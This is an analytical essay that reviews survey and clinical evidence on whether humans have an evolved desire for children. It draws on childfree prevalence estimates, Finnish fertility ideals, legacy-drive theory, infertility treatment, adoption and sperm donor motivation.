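If humans evolved a desire for children, nearly everyone should be able to feel it, so people who don't want children are an obvious test of this idea. Their number depends heavily on how researchers define them. Many people who decide against having children have felt some wish for them, so they are not exceptions to a universal desire.

### How many people do not want children

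In *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults*, Neal and Neal (2023) sorted 1,000 adults in Michigan into six groups. They first asked whether people had ever had a child, including step- and adopted children. They then asked those without children whether they planned to have or adopt any. Those who said no were asked, "Do you wish you had or could have biological or adopted children?"

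| Group | Answers | Share of Michigan adults |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Have or have had a child | 52.8% |
| Childfree | Plan none and don't wish for any | 20.9% |
| Not yet parents | Plan to have a child | 11.5% |
| Undecided | Don't know whether they plan to | 7.4% |
| Childless | Plan none but wish they had or could have one | 4.3% |
| Ambivalent | Plan none and don't know whether they wish for one | 3.1% |

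Under these definitions, a woman who is postponing motherhood until 35 is not childfree. An infertile man is childfree if he is content without children, but not if he wishes he had them.

Other definitions give very different counts. Hollander, in *Women Who Are Fecund but Do Not Wish to Have Children*, reports an older American estimate that 7% of women aged 35 to 44 were voluntarily childless. These women had never given birth, did not expect to, and either were fertile or had chosen sterilisation as contraception. This definition includes fertile women who want a child but have given up on finding a partner, and excludes infertile women who never wanted children.

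Surveys that ask whether people expect to have children also count many who would like children but don't expect to have them. In 2023, 47% of American non-parents under 50 thought they were unlikely to have children, up from 37% in 2018, according to *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don’t Have Children* (Minkin, Horowitz and Aragão, 2024), a Pew Research Center report. The share who don't want any is much lower in the National Survey of Family Growth, a large government survey. It was 29% of non-parents in 2023, up from 14% in 2002, while the share who planned to have children fell from 79% to 59%, according to *MSU study finds number of those who never want children is growing* (DeJong, 2025).

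In *Sample, time, and wording effects on estimating the prevalence of childfree adults* (2024), Neal, Neal and Kelly found 83 national estimates of the share of Japanese adults who are childfree, ranging from 1.2% to 40.3%. The odds of being counted as childfree were 2.5 times as high when surveys asked whether people expected children as when they asked whether people wanted them. At that ratio, if 5% of a group say they don't want children, about 12% would say they don't expect any. After allowing for wording, sex, marital status and year, Neal, Neal and Kelly estimated that 5.6% of Japanese adults aged 18 to 50 were childfree in 2020.

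Recent American figures are much higher. In the autumn of 2024, Neal and Neal (2026), in *The spatial distribution of the U.S. childfree population*, asked 20,118 adults in all 50 states almost the same three questions. The childfree share of adults ranged from 9.4% in Louisiana to 22% in California, and 31% of non-parents aged 18 to 44 were childfree. Verasight's *Roughly a quarter of Americans say they're childfree by choice* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 adults in which 23% said yes to the question "Are you childfree?", which came with an explanation of the term.

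All these surveys measure what people want now, so a woman of 60 who longed for children at 30 but no longer minds not having them would count as childfree. Minkin and colleagues also asked about past wishes. Among 2,542 Americans aged 50 and over without children, 38% said they had wanted children at some time, 25% had been unsure, and 32% had never wanted any.

People who never wanted children are a small share of the population. Aarssen and Altman cite figures showing that 18% of American women aged 40 to 44 had no children in 2008. If about a third of those women never wanted any, that third makes up roughly 6% of women their age. In the Michigan survey, by contrast, 21% of adults aged 40 and over were childfree. People who stopped wanting children can't account for the whole gap, because 21% is more than the 18% of women in the 2008 figures who had no children for any reason. The Michigan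 sample may also have included an unusually high share of non-parents.

The 6% figure is more relevant to whether the desire is universal, since anyone who once wanted a child was able to feel it. The estimate is rough and relies on older people remembering what they wanted decades ago.

### No wish, or a wish that something else outweighs

Minkin and colleagues asked 770 adults under 50 who thought they were unlikely to have children about ten possible reasons. The most common major reason, given by 57%, was that they just didn't want to. Wanting to focus on other things, such as a job, was a major reason for 44%, and not being able to afford a child was one for 36%. A quarter cited not having found the right partner, and a similar share cited worries about the environment. Only 20% cited not really liking children.

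In *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, Cohen (2026) reanalysed these answers to see how the reasons overlapped. He grouped not liking children, not wanting them and wanting to focus on other things as "don't want" reasons, and 67% of respondents gave at least one of these as a major reason. Fewer than 1% gave cost as their only major reason. Of those who named the environment or the state of the world, 82% also gave a "don't want" reason. Cohen concludes that most respondents prefer a life without children, rather than wanting children and being prevented from having them.

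This is good evidence that money is not the only thing keeping most of them from having children. But Cohen's category includes both people who have never felt a desire for a child and people who feel one but care more about their work, so being in the category does not show that someone lacks the desire.

Of the respondents, 67% gave "don't want" reasons, but only 14.5% gave those reasons and no others. Most of the rest of the 67% also named an obstacle such as cost or the lack of a partner. These obstacles may have outweighed a real wish for children, or respondents with no such wish may have just agreed that children are expensive. Even someone who has longed for a baby could decide against having one and answer "I just don't want to."

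A survey could distinguish people who lack a desire for children from those deterred by circumstances by asking whether they would want a child if money, health and a partner were no obstacle, and whether they had ever longed for one. The 2008 Finnish survey came closest to this. Only 9% of its respondents without children were voluntarily childless, and almost none of that group had ever felt baby longing.

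For *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026) surveyed 7,975 Americans aged 25 to 45 and showed them descriptions of lives that differed at random in relationships, children, careers, finances and home ownership. Never-married people aged 25 to 34 without children thought each of the other four factors would add much more to life satisfaction than children would. They expected children to reduce the satisfaction of someone without a fulfilling relationship.

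The signalling hypothesis predicts that people's wish for children depends on having a good partner, but this would also be sensible simply because raising a child alone is hard. The experiment measured what people thought would make a life satisfying, which may differ from what they long for.

Respondents who had married and had children thought that children added to life satisfaction. Kearney and colleagues note that these respondents may have valued children more to begin with, or that having children may have changed their minds. If having children changed their minds, people without children tend to undervalue children. By Samuelson and Swinkels's reasoning, an inherited desire for a child could correct that kind of mistake, provided that people in the past made it too.

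The wish for children also differs greatly between social groups. In the same survey, interest in having children was highest among religious and conservative men and lowest among non-religious and liberal women. Burge (2026), in *Why Don't Religious Nones Want Kids?*, reports that among older childless Americans, the religious divide has more to do with desire than circumstances. In Neal and Neal's model of the 50-state data, the chance of being childfree was 3% for a conservative, non-white woman of 30 with a partner and 44% for a liberal, single white man of 50.

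These differences suggest that upbringing and experience strongly influence whether people want children. But not wanting children may also make people more likely to stay single or leave a church, which could explain some of the differences.

Men were more likely than women to be childfree in both the Michigan and the 50-state surveys. This is unexpected given the Finnish results, in which women longed for a baby more often than men did. The considered wish for a child and the longing for a baby therefore seem to differ in who feels them as well as in how they feel.

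### Whether people change their minds

Two thirds of the childfree adults in Michigan said they had decided in their teens or twenties, and another 6% said they had decided before the age of ten. Some of them may be remembering an early doubt as a decision. About 39% of the childfree, or about 8% of all the adults surveyed, said they had decided before the age of 20. Yet *Prevalence of childfree adults before and after Dobbs v Jackson in Michigan* cites a national survey in which only 1.7% of male high school seniors were childfree in 2000, and 6.2% in 2019. Most of the Michigan adults had left school well before 2019. The gap is large, though the two surveys differ in wording and in whom they covered.

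Neal and Neal also tested the common belief that people who decide early not to have children will change their minds. Childfree people who said they had decided in their teens were 45 on average. Neal and Neal argue that this group would be young if most early deciders changed their minds.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose that equal numbers of people at every age from 20 to 80 had decided at 20 not to have children. If none of them changed their minds, their average age would be 50. If half had a child at 35, the average age of those remaining in the group would still be about 45. If three quarters did, it would be about 40. The margin of error around the Michigan average runs from about 40 to 50, so the result is compatible with almost any of these cases.

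Only a study that follows the same people over time can show how many change their minds about having children. Neal and Neal cite one in which, before they turned 30, most permanently childless women already expected to have no children. But that result covers only women who never became mothers, so it leaves out those who expected to have no children but later had them. In their later work, Neal and Neal define being childfree as a "momentary status" that a person can enter or leave.

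Neal and Neal compared regret among parents and childfree people aged 70 and over in Michigan by asking how strongly they disagreed with the statement "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". Higher scores meant more regret, and parents scored 3.87 out of 7 while childfree people scored 3.30. The difference was not statistically significant, so the older childfree people were not clearly more regretful than the parents.

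However, the statement doesn't mention children, so a parent might be thinking of a bad first marriage. The definition of childfree also excludes people who regret having no children. A 75-year-old woman who chose not to have children and now wishes she had would say so when asked the third question and be classified as childless. The comparison therefore can't show how many people come to regret the choice.

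### The rise in Finland

*Birth cohort changes in fertility ideals* combined six Finnish surveys from 2007 to 2018 that asked people for their own ideal number of children. Among childless respondents aged 20 to 35, the share whose ideal was zero was about five times as high for those born in the early 1990s as for those born in the late 1970s.

| Year of birth | Men with an ideal of zero | Women with an ideal of zero |
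|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | 4% | 4% |
| 1980–84 | 7% | 10% |
| 1985–89 | 19% | 18% |
| 1990–94 | 20% | 21% |

People who wanted at least one child had much the same ideal number of children in every generation. The average ideal therefore fell mainly because more people wanted none.

The 2007 and 2008 surveys went out by post, and family-minded people may have been more likely to reply. The later surveys used an online panel, and all the respondents born in 1990–94 came from that panel. The researchers got the same results when they left out either postal survey, but each time the other one stayed in the analysis.

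Another bias works in the opposite direction, so the true rise may be larger than the table suggests. The people born in the late 1970s were nearly all around 30 when they answered, and many who wanted children had already had them. Those still without children should have included an unusually large share who didn't want any, yet only 4% gave zero as their ideal number of children. The American government survey also found a rise, but a smaller one.

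Fifteen years is about half a generation, which is too short for genetic change to explain the Finnish figures. If the figures are accurate, something in young Finns' surroundings must have changed their answers, and at least three quarters of those whose ideal number of children is zero would probably have answered differently had they been born 15 years earlier.

The rise counts against the idea that everyone, whatever their circumstances, has a desire for children strong enough to determine their ideal family size. Like the reported fall in baby longing, it could reflect either fewer cues for an evolved desire or a weaker social expectation of having children. The desire may also have stayed the same while competing desires grew stronger. People are supposed to ignore obstacles when they state their ideal, but someone who values her freedom may well give zero as her ideal even though she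 feels drawn to babies.

### What a minority without the wish can show

A minority of people have never wanted a child, but this does not show that the desire for children did not evolve. These people may differ genetically, may have grown up in unusual circumstances, or may never have encountered whatever normally prompts the desire. Sexual desire also varies greatly, and some people feel no sexual attraction to anyone, but few scientists conclude from this that sexual desire did not evolve.

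The size of the minority who do not want children matters. If a desire for children had been essential to reproduction for hundreds of thousands of years, selection should have left few people unable to feel it. A figure of 6% would fit this better than 30%. But the 30% describes young non-parents at a particular time, many of whom may want children later or may have wanted them less than something else. Since people's surroundings can raise the figure quickly, the lowest reliable figures are the best guide to how many people are incapable of wanting children.

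Even if very few people said they wanted no children, that wouldn't show that the desire for children evolved. Only 4% of childless Finns born in the late 1970s gave zero as their ideal number of children, but they grew up in a society where nearly everyone expected to have a family, and some may have given the usual answer without much thought.

Evidence from more countries would help distinguish a learned wish for children from an inherited one. Beltran-Trejo (2026), in *New study*, describes a United Nations Population Fund survey of more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories, which found that many young people still value partnership and parenthood. The survey covered only people with internet access, and people can value parenthood without wanting a child. But the finding is some evidence against the idea that young people everywhere are losing interest in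 having children.

### Legacy drive

Aarssen and Altman offer an evolutionary explanation of why so many women now choose to have no children. They propose that once our ancestors understood that they would die, they found comfort in the thought of leaving something of themselves behind. Children could carry on a parent's genes, as well as the parent's ideas and habits, which Aarssen and Altman call memes. Selection therefore favoured people who wanted a legacy, because they tended to seek it through children. It also favoured a love of leisure, which distracted people from their anxiety about death for long enough to reproduce.

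A scientific discovery or a famous name can satisfy the wish for a legacy without passing on any genes. Aarssen and Altman argue that this did little harm to men's reproduction, because a man could pursue fame while women bore and raised his children. Until recently, women had little freedom to pursue fame or leisure, so selection never removed the inclination to prefer these to motherhood. Now that women can choose, motherhood and other kinds of legacy compete for their time.

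The theory predicts that women who care most about achievement should want fewer children, and that this link should be weaker in men. To test it, Aarssen and Altman emailed people at Queen's University in Canada and received 1,115 responses, mostly from students. They asked each person how many biological children they would like and had them rate the importance of five goals from 1 to 5. A negative correlation in the table means people who cared more about the goal tended to want fewer children.

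| Goal | Correlation in 764 women | Correlation in 351 men |
|---|---|---|
| Generating new ideas or discoveries | −0.162 | −0.022 |
| Achieving fame | −0.103 | −0.017 |
| Having a rewarding career | −0.069 | −0.021 |
| Being wealthy | 0.041 | −0.017 |
| Inspiring others with one's religious beliefs | 0.165 | −0.074 |

The correlations for ideas, fame and religion are statistically significant in women, and none of them are in men, but all are very weak. Interest in new ideas, with a correlation of −0.162, accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how many children the women wanted. One-question measures are crude, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Nearly everyone also rated a rewarding career as important, so ratings of that goal varied too little to explain much.

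The prediction is about a difference between the sexes, so a significant result in women and none in men is not enough to support it. A standard test of whether two correlations differ gives a p-value of about 0.03 for new ideas, 0.2 for fame and 0.5 for a career. With five goals to compare, at least one difference as strong as the one for new ideas would occur by chance about one time in seven.

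The clearest sex difference is for religion (p < 0.001), and it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Women who wanted to inspire others with their beliefs, which is a way of passing on ideas, tended to want more children. Aarssen and Altman suggest that religious devotion, unlike other kinds of legacy, does not compete with having children. That may be true, but religious communities also encourage large families, which explains the result without a legacy drive.

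Ordinary conflicts over time would explain the other correlations. A woman who hopes to make discoveries may expect to lose more working hours to motherhood than a man would lose to fatherhood. She may simply enjoy research and never think about what will outlive her. The survey had no questions about fear of death or the wish to be remembered, so researchers can't use it to distinguish her from a woman who wants a legacy.

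Aarssen and Altman also expected men to want more children than women, because men had long been free to act on their preferences. But the averages were almost the same, at 2.20 children for men and 2.24 for women. They suggest that men's reproductive success used to depend mainly on sex drive, or that young men now expect to share the childcare. Either explanation could be right, but the result gives little support to their theory, which could also have explained men wanting more children.

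Legacy was at most a modest concern in other surveys. The childless Israelis who rated their reasons for wanting children ranked continuity well below enjoying and caring for the child. In the Pew survey, 11% of non-parents aged 50 and over often worried about having someone to carry on their values and traditions, compared with 35% who worried about money and 19% about being lonely. Among parents of the same age, 17% worried about their values and traditions. The non-parents might worry less because their work is their legacy, which would fit the theory, or because most of them don't care much about leaving one.

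Aarssen and Altman predict that the childfree lifestyle will eventually give way to a culture with a strong "parenting drive". Women who don't want children can now avoid having them, so any genes that contribute to that preference should become rarer, while genes that make people want to be parents should spread. Aarssen and Altman suggest that the high number of children their young respondents wanted might be an early sign of this change, but they had no earlier survey for comparison. They also suggest that the women had simply learned to think of two children as ideal. Since then, the childfree share of American non-parents has grown.

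That growth doesn't refute the prediction, because culture can change much faster than genes. But Aarssen and Altman expect that few children will inherit a childfree disposition even in the next generation. That is far too fast, because the siblings of childfree people carry many of the same genetic variants and often have children. The American sibling data also suggest that genes have only a small influence on how many children young people expect to have. The slower version of the prediction requires only ordinary selection on an inherited wish for children, not legacy drive.

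## Infertility treatment, adoption and sperm donation

Infertile people often spend years and a great deal of money trying to have a child, which is stronger evidence that they want one than a survey answer. Their choices are also informative because fertility treatment, adoption and sperm donation separate sex, genetic descendants and raising a child, which usually come together.

| Option | Sex | Genetic descendants | A child to raise |
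|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with contraception | Yes | No | No |
| Conceiving through sex and keeping the baby | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fertility treatment with a couple's own eggs and sperm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fertility treatment with a donor's eggs or sperm | No | For one partner | Yes |
| Adoption | No | No | Yes |
| Donating sperm or eggs | No | Yes | No |

Technology can also separate pregnancy from genetic parenthood. A woman who uses a donor's egg can carry a child who isn't genetically hers, and a woman who hires a surrogate can have a genetic child without carrying it.

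### Having a child without sex

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) requires a woman to inject herself with hormones for about two weeks. A doctor then collects her eggs with a needle, laboratory staff fertilise them, and the doctor places an embryo in her womb. A single cycle usually costs $15,000 to $20,000 in the United States, and most cycles don't lead to a birth. Even so, IVF accounted for about 2.6% of American births in 2023.

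IVF doesn't give patients sexual pleasure, so they must want a child for some other reason. Seeking IVF is better evidence of a desire for a child than stopping contraception, because couples might stop partly because they dislike condoms or the pill. But it doesn't show whether patients inherited the desire or learned it.

The number of patients is also a poor measure of how strongly a population wants children. Rotkirch argues that economic incentives increasingly favour having children at ages when conceiving is harder, and that fertility technology can make people think they can safely wait. Demand for treatment could therefore rise because people start later, even if they want children no more than before.

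Infertility patients limit what they will accept to have a child. *Driving factors in treatment decision-making of patients seeking medical assistance for infertility* reviews experiments in which patients chose between hypothetical treatments. They gave relatively little weight to the physical burden of treatment, but they never considered a higher chance of pregnancy more important than avoiding risks to the child's health. Real treatment may be harder than patients expect, since psychological strain is a common reason for stopping treatment.

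*Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* (Thirup, Skytte and colleagues, 2025) reports that a growing share of the demand for donor sperm comes from single women and same-sex couples. A single heterosexual woman could try to conceive with a casual partner for free. She may prefer a clinic because it tests the sperm and the donor will have no claim on the child, but whatever her reason, she is trying to have a child without a sexual relationship. A lesbian couple cannot conceive together through sex, and more than half of the gay and lesbian people in the Swiss survey wanted a child.

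These patients are also evidence against the view that people want children only because others press them to, since until recently others discouraged them from having children. *The Dutchman with 550 kids, Telegram's founder with 100* (Stadtmauer, 2026) describes how women began to ask in the 1990s why only married women should have access to donor sperm. Few families urge an unmarried son to find an egg donor and a surrogate, yet some single men do so. Still, these people grew up with the same stories about family life as everyone else, so they may have learned to want children even though nobody expected them to act on it.

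### Distress at being unable to have a child

Most studies of infertile people recruit from clinics, where everyone already wants a child. Cancer can make people infertile whether or not they want children, so cancer survivors vary more in how much they want them. For *Threat of biographical disruption* (2018), Ussher, Perz and colleagues surveyed 878 Australians who had had cancer and interviewed 78 of them. But the participants had answered advertisements for a study of cancer and fertility, so people who cared about having children were probably still overrepresented.

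Of those who answered the question, 60% of the women and 54% of the men said they had wanted to be a parent for as long as they could remember. Similar shares felt they were "born to be a parent", and about 70% of each sex considered parenthood a more important goal than a satisfying career. Women were more likely than men to say that their fertility problems made them feel empty. Many participants could still imagine a happy life without a child.

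The interviewees described different losses, and only some of their distress was about wanting to raise a child. One woman had always wanted to have "that growing baby inside", while another felt isolated because her friends were having their second children. A 24-year-old man feared that he would not "leave something of myself on the earth after I die", which is close to what Aarssen and Altman mean by legacy drive. A quarter of the women and a third of the men agreed that it is hard to feel like a true adult without a child.

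Strong grief over infertility shows that the wish for a child is important to people, but people also grieve for lost careers and countries, and selection can hardly have favoured a specific desire for those. Some participants called their wish innate, but they had no way of knowing this. It would help to know whether the distress fades in people who adopt. If it does, the main loss was a child to raise, but if not, they were also grieving for a pregnancy or a genetic child.

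### Preferring a genetically related child

Most infertile people seem to prefer having a genetically related child. *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis* calls this preference widespread, citing a 2017 study of infertile men and women. One of the American couples interviewed for *A conceptual framework for patient-centered fertility treatment* ruled out any treatment involving another person's genetic material. Others preferred to use their own eggs and sperm but would consider a donor if treatment failed.

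Not everyone prefers to have genetically related children. *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults* found that only 34% of the 244 people who answered thought it important to be genetically related to their children. The share was 71% among those who had taken steps to preserve their fertility, for example by freezing sperm or eggs, and 31% among the rest. These percentages imply that fewer than 20 people had taken such steps, so the 71% is very uncertain. Many participants also didn't want children, so they had little reason to care about genetic relatedness.

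The preference for a genetic child could come from an evolved interest in descendants, but people also have practical reasons for it. Using their own eggs and sperm spares a couple the cost of a donor and the question of what to tell the child. People may also feel more secure that the child is theirs to raise when nobody else has a genetic link to it. Some of the single men interviewed for *Single fathers' experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy to start a family* chose a surrogate who would carry an embryo made from a different woman's egg, so that the surrogate would have no genetic link to the baby. One man felt more comfortable because the surrogate would be "just growing my baby rather than giving me yours". He would have been the genetic father either way, so this arrangement gave him no extra descendants.

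The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) gives a similar example in a July 2026 position paper. Parents who have used a donor may want the same one for their next child, partly because they think it will strengthen the bond between the siblings. Using the same donor does not change how many genetic descendants the parents have. People may therefore value genetic ties because they believe these ties hold families together, and they could have learned that belief.

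### What people accept when they can't have one

Many people who cannot have a genetic child still try to have a child. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* (Pacey, Lassen and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8% of European fertility treatment cycles in 2018 and 2019 used donated eggs. Patients often go abroad for them. A Council of the European Union document reports that about half of Europe's egg donation treatments take place in Spain, mostly for women thought to come from other countries. It also reports that one leading Danish sperm and egg bank estimates it has helped create over 85,000 children.

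A woman who uses a donor's egg goes through pregnancy and birth for a child who carries another woman's genes. If she cared only about having her own genetic descendants, she would be wasting her effort. She might be doing it partly for a partner who is the genetic father, but a single woman who uses both donor eggs and donor sperm cannot have that reason.

Adoption gives people a child to raise but not a genetic descendant, unless the child is a relative. Few children are available to adopt, so the small number of adoptions does not show that few people would accept an unrelated child. International adoptions fell by more than 90% between 2004 and the early 2020s, mainly because countries restricted them. People who adopt often wait for years, and the child may be school-aged and have suffered abuse or neglect. A couple who decline to adopt such a child might have gladly adopted a newborn.

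An evolved desire for a child could easily lead people to adopt. In the past, the baby a woman gave birth to was always genetically hers, so a desire for a baby to raise would have produced descendants even if it wasn't specifically a desire for a genetic child. In new circumstances, we would expect the same desire to lead to adoption. Adoption also fits Foster's view that people want children because they need to nurture. But if nurturing were all that mattered, it is unclear why so many people try for a genetic child first.

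Comparing adoption with pregnancy cannot settle whether people want a genetic child or only a child to nurture, because adoptive mothers do not experience pregnancy and usually miss the child's first months. A fairer test would be to ask people who cannot carry a child to choose between adopting a newborn and having a surrogate carry their own embryo, with the same cost and waiting time. Those who cared only about nurturing should have no preference, unless they thought one baby would be healthier or more securely theirs.

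### How many men would donate sperm

Sperm donation is the reverse of adoption, since the donor has genetic descendants whom other people raise. Many men say they are open to it. In an Ipsos survey for the British charity PET, 53% of men in the United Kingdom said they would consider donating and 20% said they never would. In YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2022), 44% of American men said they had not donated but would consider it for payment, and 32% said they would not. The shares are somewhat lower among students. *Non-donors' attitudes towards sperm donation and their willingness to donate* (Provoost, Van Rompuy and Pennings, 2018) found that 34% of 1,012 male students would consider it. *Worlds apart or two sides of the same coin?* (Flatscher-Thöni, Böttcher and colleagues, 2020) classed 39% of male students in Austria as potential sperm donors, but only 17% of female students as potential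 egg donors.

Far fewer men have actually donated, though it is hard to say how many. In the YouGov survey, 6% of the men said they had donated sperm and 3% of the women said they had donated eggs. These figures can't be right, because 3% of American women is well over three million people, far more than the country's clinics have ever treated as egg donors. The respondents came from an online panel, and even a few careless answers can greatly inflate a figure this small. *Understanding the Reasons Why Men and Women Do Not Donate Gametes* (Whyte, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reported six donors among 352 Australian men, or 1.7%. This is more believable but could also be too high, because people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer an advertisement for the survey.

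Far more men say they would consider donating sperm than donate. Pacey, Pennings and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men applying to be sperm donors*, cite a calculation that the United Kingdom needs at least 400 new donors a year. Roughly 400,000 British men turn 18 each year, and if 53% of them would consider donating, that makes 212,000. If one in twenty of these men applied once in his life, there would be 10,600 applications a year, and banks would need to accept fewer than 4% of them to get 400 donors. Yet demand exceeds supply in most countries, according to Whyte and colleagues.

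The answers that Whyte and colleagues collected help explain the gap. About a third of the men had not thought about donating sperm. One said that nobody had asked him, and another would "happily be a sperm donor" but had little motivation to go out of his way. People don't usually talk this way about something they long for, and a childless man who wanted descendants above all would not wait to be asked.

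### What happens to men who apply

Pacey and colleagues, who all work for or advise the sperm bank Cryos, followed 11,712 men who applied to its branches in Denmark and the United States in 2018 and 2019. Of these men, 444 (3.8%) became donors whose sperm the bank could release for use. The share was 6.5% in Denmark and 1.0% in the United States. Acceptance rates elsewhere range from 3.6% at a clinic in north-east England to 23% at a Chinese sperm bank, although the Chinese figure excludes men who had already failed to meet the basic requirements.

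At the sperm bank Cryos, 55% of the men who applied to be donors dropped out or stopped replying. More than a third of all applicants left before giving a sample, having done little more than fill in an online form. The bank rejected 40%, mainly because of health risks, poor sperm quality after freezing or failure to meet basic criteria such as age. About 1% were still on a waiting list.

However, the bank rejected about 4,720 of the men who persisted and accepted 444, or roughly one in twelve. The low number of donors therefore results from both men's weak commitment and the bank's strict selection. Some men may also have dropped out because they expected to be rejected.

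Donating eggs is much more demanding than donating sperm. At Cryos in Florida, 61 of the 2,443 women who applied over the same two years (2.5%) succeeded, compared with 1.0% of the men who applied in the United States. The bank paid the women $5,000 or more per donation, while an accepted sperm sample earned about €65 to €70. Women could donate up to six times, and each donation usually went to one recipient and occasionally to two, so an egg donor could have genetic children in several families without being pregnant.

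### How many descendants a donor could have

A sperm donor can have many more children than he could easily raise. The number depends on how many families may use his sperm and how many children each family has. The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* reports that one Danish donor had 53 children in 39 Belgian families, an average of 1.36 per family. The next table applies this average to various limits on families per donor, most of them from ESHRE.

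| Limit | Families | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium and Sweden | 6 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 14 |
| Denmark and the Netherlands | 12 | 16 |
| ESHRE's eventual goal for all countries | 15 | 20 |
| ESHRE's first proposal for the European Union | 50 | 68 |
| Highest limit that some sperm banks set themselves | 75 | 102 |

British adults have slightly fewer than two children on average, so a donor who reached the UK limit would have about seven times as many, without having to provide for any of them. Many donors never reach the limit, but some could exceed it, because national limits don't necessarily cover sperm that a bank sends abroad and there is no international limit. The number of children a limit allows also depends on what it counts. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s article *Europæisk organisation anbefaler fælles grænse for børn per donor* (2026) describes Denmark's limit as 12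 pregnancies rather than 12 families, which would mean about 12 children instead of 16.

The chance of rejection doesn't cancel this advantage. If 3.8% of applicants succeed and each successful one has 14 children, the average applicant has about 0.5 children. That is a generous estimate, because it assumes that every accepted donor reaches the limit. But applying takes only an online form and a few appointments, so a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would consider it well worth trying. He could also have children in the usual way.

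### Why men donate

Donors most often say they want to help people who can't have children, according to *Psychosocial aspects of identity-release gamete donation*, an overview of research on donors whose children can learn who they are. Some also want to confirm that they are fertile, spread their genes or possibly have a child in their life later. Sperm donors mention spreading their genes more often than egg donors do.

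Thirup and colleagues interviewed 19 rejected applicants in Denmark, and an unusually high number, nine, gave passing on their genes as a primary reason for applying. Some of the nine had almost given up hope of having children because of their age or because they had no partner. Others didn't want to be parents at all. One red-haired man felt a duty to keep red hair from dying out. The sample is too small to establish how common this motive is, especially since 188 men had been invited.

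The men who wanted to pass on their genes weren't necessarily indifferent to the children. One, who didn't want to be a parent, liked the idea of "a biological heir who was searching for me". Another thought it would be nice if someone contacted him in 18 years to ask where they came from. These men wanted to matter to somebody, and a man who cared only about leaving descendants would have no need to meet them.

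Freeman, Jadva and colleagues surveyed sperm donors on a website that connects them with recipients (*Online sperm donation*, 2016). The donors' most important motive was helping others, followed by reproductive motives such as passing on their genes. Half said that payment was not important at all. *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men donating sperm online or through a sperm bank* found that online donors cared more about having children and less about money than sperm bank donors did. Helping others was "very important" to 87% of the online donors and 63% of the sperm bank donors.

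Helping others is a respectable motive, so donors may exaggerate it. *Experiences and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors more than ten years ago* reports that many of the men had been students who wanted easy money, although all of them also mentioned helping infertile people. One remembered that he could deliver his sample, go home "and not spend a thought more on it". He may have become the genetic father of several children without any apparent wish for descendants.

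Donors' views on limits support the same conclusion. ESHRE cites a 2020 survey of 233 active donors in Denmark and the United States in which 19% preferred a limit of ten children or fewer. Almost half either felt comfortable with more than 100 or thought the number didn't matter, but this figure doesn't separate men who would love to have 100 children from men who don't care. In an earlier Swedish survey, only 2.6% of 88 sperm donors found an unlimited number acceptable, so very few can have wanted as many descendants as possible.

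### Men with hundreds of children

A few men have had very large numbers of children through sperm donation. In 2023 a Dutch court banned a man from donating again after it emerged that he had at least 550 children. According to ESHRE, he had donated to several clinics and sperm banks as well as privately. His lawyer said that he wanted to help people who could not otherwise conceive. That may have been one motive, but it doesn't fully explain why he went so far beyond the Dutch guidelines. He may also have enjoyed being in demand, or have wanted many descendants.

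Stadtmauer's history of sperm donation also includes Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, who has about 100 children through donation. Durov wrote in 2024 that he began because a friend asked for help, and that the head of the clinic then told him it was his civic duty to donate more. In 2025 he said that these children would share his fortune equally with the children he had with his partners.

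In other cases, the number of children is little evidence of what the donor wanted, because a sperm bank decided where to send his sperm. Cryos sent the sperm of the Danish man with 53 Belgian children to 24 countries. Those children were born to 39 families, more than six times Belgium's limit on families per donor. Another donor, who unknowingly carried a rare gene variant that causes cancer, has at least 197 children in various countries. Either man could have donated because he was a student who needed the money.

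Unregulated donation seems to be growing. Willows (2026), in *Risk Assessment*, reports on a PET event about the increasing use of informal donors and the problems it causes. Donors and recipients can now find each other more easily than ever. Voxeurop's *Inside the 'Tinder for sperm'* describes Y Factor, an app whose new users choose between "IVF, in-home insemination, or intercourse". A man who offers only intercourse might want descendants or just sex, so these donors are poor evidence of a separate desire for children. Donors who send a sample by courier are better evidence, since they get no sex and often no payment.

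### Whether low interest shows that men don't want descendants

Some writers on natural selection conclude from the shortage of sperm donors that men don't want descendants for their own sake. The objection that the chance of rejection deters men from applying is one of the weaker ones, because applying takes so little effort.

People readily use new inventions to get what they already want, as when they buy food in supermarkets. This weakens another objection, that sperm donation is too new for selection to have made men want to do it. Sperm freezing became practical only between the 1960s and the 1980s, but a man who wanted descendants as an end in itself would only have to understand what a sperm bank does to want to donate. The novelty of donation matters more if men's desire for children depends on experiences such as falling in love or holding a friend's baby, because applying to donate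 sperm involves neither.

Donation also has social and legal drawbacks. Anyone conceived with sperm donated through a British clinic since April 2005 can learn the donor's identity at 18, as HFEA's *Less than four in 100 men accepted to be sperm donors* explains. A donor may worry about strangers appearing at his door, or about what a future wife will think. One man told Whyte and colleagues that he was afraid of having to pay child support. Donating through a clinic can prevent this, but private donors may be legally responsible for their children. About 9% of the men in the Australian survey called donation strange or taboo, or gave similar social reasons for not having donated.

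These drawbacks surely deter some men, but fathers accept far greater ones. Raising a child takes years of work and a large part of a family's income, and most men still want to do it. If descendants were what they valued, they should be willing to have a few awkward conversations in exchange for 14 of them. Being identifiable doesn't deter every donor either. At Cryos, 27% of the donors who first chose to keep their identity secret later agreed to its release, while only 11% switched the other way.

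The best objection is that donation doesn't let a man raise a child, which is what he wants. A man can long for a son to take fishing and have no interest in one he will never meet. Many infertile couples go to great trouble for a child who is genetically related to only one of them or to neither, whereas sperm banks have to pay men to have genetic children whom others will raise. The low interest in donation is therefore good evidence that few men want descendants as an end in itself, but almost no evidence about whether they want a child to raise.

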